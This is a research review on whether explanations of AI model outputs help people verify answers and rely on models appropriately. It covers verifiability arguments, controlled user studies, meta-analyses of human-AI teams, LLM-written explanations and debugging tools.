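A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation must still decide whether to accept it, even if the accompanying explanation describes the model perfectly. Researchers have tested thousands of people and found that explanations usually do not have the effect their supporters expect, which is that people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

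### When an explanation lets a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a joint decision only if it lets the person verify the model's answer. Improvement here means complementary performance, in which the person and the model do better together than either would alone.

Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, and the person, working alone, is right with probability *h*. If she always follows the model, the pair is right with probability *a*, and if she always ignores it, with probability *h*. If an explanation lets her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those and solve the other problems herself:

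joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a model that is right only 10% of the time, and together they are right 82% of the time. This assumes that the person does as well on the problems the model gets wrong as on the rest.

The main example is a maze. The model predicts whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the explanation for a "yes" is a drawing of the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one is faulty. Whether a path is enough to verify the answer also depends on the question. If the model has to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit does not show that the others are further away.

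Feature scores rarely allow such a check. Fok and Weld describe a model that labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights look sensible, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, which a person discovers only by reading the whole text. The loan officer can learn from Shapley values how much income and debt contributed to a score, but not whether the applicant would repay. More faithful feature scores would not change this. By contrast, the path drawn through the maze would be just as useful for checking the answer even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

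Fok and Weld sorted earlier results on 29 tasks. All five tasks whose explanations allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people did well enough with only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, and some of those judgements are debatable. For example, they count written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic questions.

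### Experiments with rules and simple models

Checking an explanation also takes time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants saw a list of if-then rules, a situation and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rules concerned meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The analysis covered 452 of 600 recruits, mainly those who had passed the practice questions.

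| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| One term in the rule's output | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A new concept is a term that one rule defines and another uses, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition wherever it was needed. Accuracy changed little, perhaps because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. But this task tests only whether people can tell if a recommendation fits its stated reasons. A loan officer could confirm that a refusal follows from the bank's rules without noticing that the rules are bad.

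*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people notice its mistakes. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same across these conditions, so the experiments are close to a direct comparison of internal and query access.

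People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate. The test also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added 350,000 dollars per bathroom. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not.

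A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference between the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout.

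This result raises a problem for Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since a linear model with two features is about as easy to read as a model can be. But the participants were members of the public recruited online, not specialists like the researchers who distrusted the asthma rule.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments varied in many other ways, so explanations may still have helped in some tasks.

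Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. Combinations did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a person who knows birds can check the AI's answer against the photograph.

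Those results came mostly from older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

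This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. The gain also does not show that people checked the answers. If the AI is more accurate than they are, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow the AI will also raise their scores.

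### Explanations written by language models

Experiments that show people answers with and without explanations can test whether the explanations help people check the answers or just persuade them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional language model. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Links to sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

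The style of an explanation may matter less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether somebody earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three groups also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

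Explanations may do less harm when people can also see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged factual claims with the help of an AI system's verdicts. Some received an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and others neither. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that explanations did not make people rely more on wrong verdicts. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

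*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit, which depended on the task. On visual puzzles, 27 students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a second study of 100 students, the AI's answer again improved accuracy, but adding a written explanation, an occlusion heat map or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference.

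Written reasons require only a request to the model, while occlusion requires access to the model's scores. But the study took its heat maps and probabilities from a specialised network and its text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it cannot isolate the effect of this difference in access.

In the third study, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of them correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written reasoning scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Students shown reasons written by experts scored 55.5%, and those shown probabilities scored 47.0%.

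Students who saw the AI's reasoning accepted 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% without it, which accounts for 16 percentage points of the 24-point gain in accuracy. The other 8 points came from correcting 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. The explanations helped students recognise correct answers and catch wrong ones, probably because they could check each step of the argument against the question. Even with the reasoning, however, students missed more than half of the AI's errors. Each group had only 20 students, and no group worked without AI.

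### Trust, understanding and correct decisions

An explanation can improve people's trust, understanding or decisions without improving the others, though studies often treat all three as a single benefit. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ mainly in what replaces a missing feature. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on cases such as suspicious payments and loan applications. None of the versions made them reliably more accurate than the model's score alone did, but several made them more confident. The version with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score, which is computed automatically, but people gave it the lowest ratings for clarity.

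Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain was about 5% of the possible improvement, less than Mayne and colleagues found when language models made the predictions, although the questions were different.

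A person who understands a model well may still not know when it is wrong. A loan officer who could predict all of a model's refusals would still not know which were mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) therefore proposes directly measuring whether a model's justifications help people tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

For loans, even a correct decision is hard to define. Suppose two applicants have identical files, the model recommends approving both, and only one repays. If researchers judge by outcomes, the loan officer was right to follow the model for one applicant and wrong to follow it for the other, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the model.

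Most research on explainable AI does not involve users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on the subject for signs of a human study. Only 253 papers matched, of which 128 (0.7% of the total) had tested their explanations on people. Some of these tests only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

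The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that mention a user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found user evaluations in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Even at that rate, most methods would not have been tested on the people they are meant to help.

### People who look for faults

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. Developers and auditors have a different task. They can compare many explanations, form a hypothesis about a fault and test it by running the model. A misleading explanation may waste an afternoon of their time, whereas it could lead a loan officer to refuse a good applicant.

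The best evidence for this view is the real faults that explanations helped people find, such as the asthma rule and the training examples behind Claude's Russian replies. But these individual successes do not show whether developers would have found more faults by spending the same time on tests. Audits by AI agents do give success rates, though mostly for planted faults, and they do not show how well people would use the same tools.

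Few controlled experiments have asked people to look for faults in a model. The original husky study had no comparison group, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter version. Participants learned to predict the output of a similarly biased classifier. Some saw explanations from one of six attribution methods, some saw no explanation, and some saw a map of visually striking areas unrelated to the classifier. They all then made predictions without explanations, so the test measured what they had learned. Julien Colin and colleagues, who first published these experiments in 2022, found that the benefit of explanations varied widely across three tasks.

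Tests of debugging tools are often very small. Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* (2025), a tool that finds groups of images on which a classifier fails, with an earlier version. All four preferred the new tool on every criterion, including usefulness for debugging, but the comparison did not measure how many faults they found with each version. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students marked suspicious concepts in image classifiers in only six sessions.

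Concept bottleneck models make such repairs easier because they first predict concepts that people have named, then use them to reach an answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which experts' corrections improved one such model's assessments of knee arthritis from X-rays. The study is good evidence that people can use readable concepts to correct errors, but the developer has to build the model around concepts that experts have labelled.

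A more direct test would measure how much an explanation helps someone repair a model. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes such a test for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The test would pair each explanation method with different kinds of malfunction and score the resulting repairs. One of the paper's hypotheses is that some explanations will make the repairs worse.
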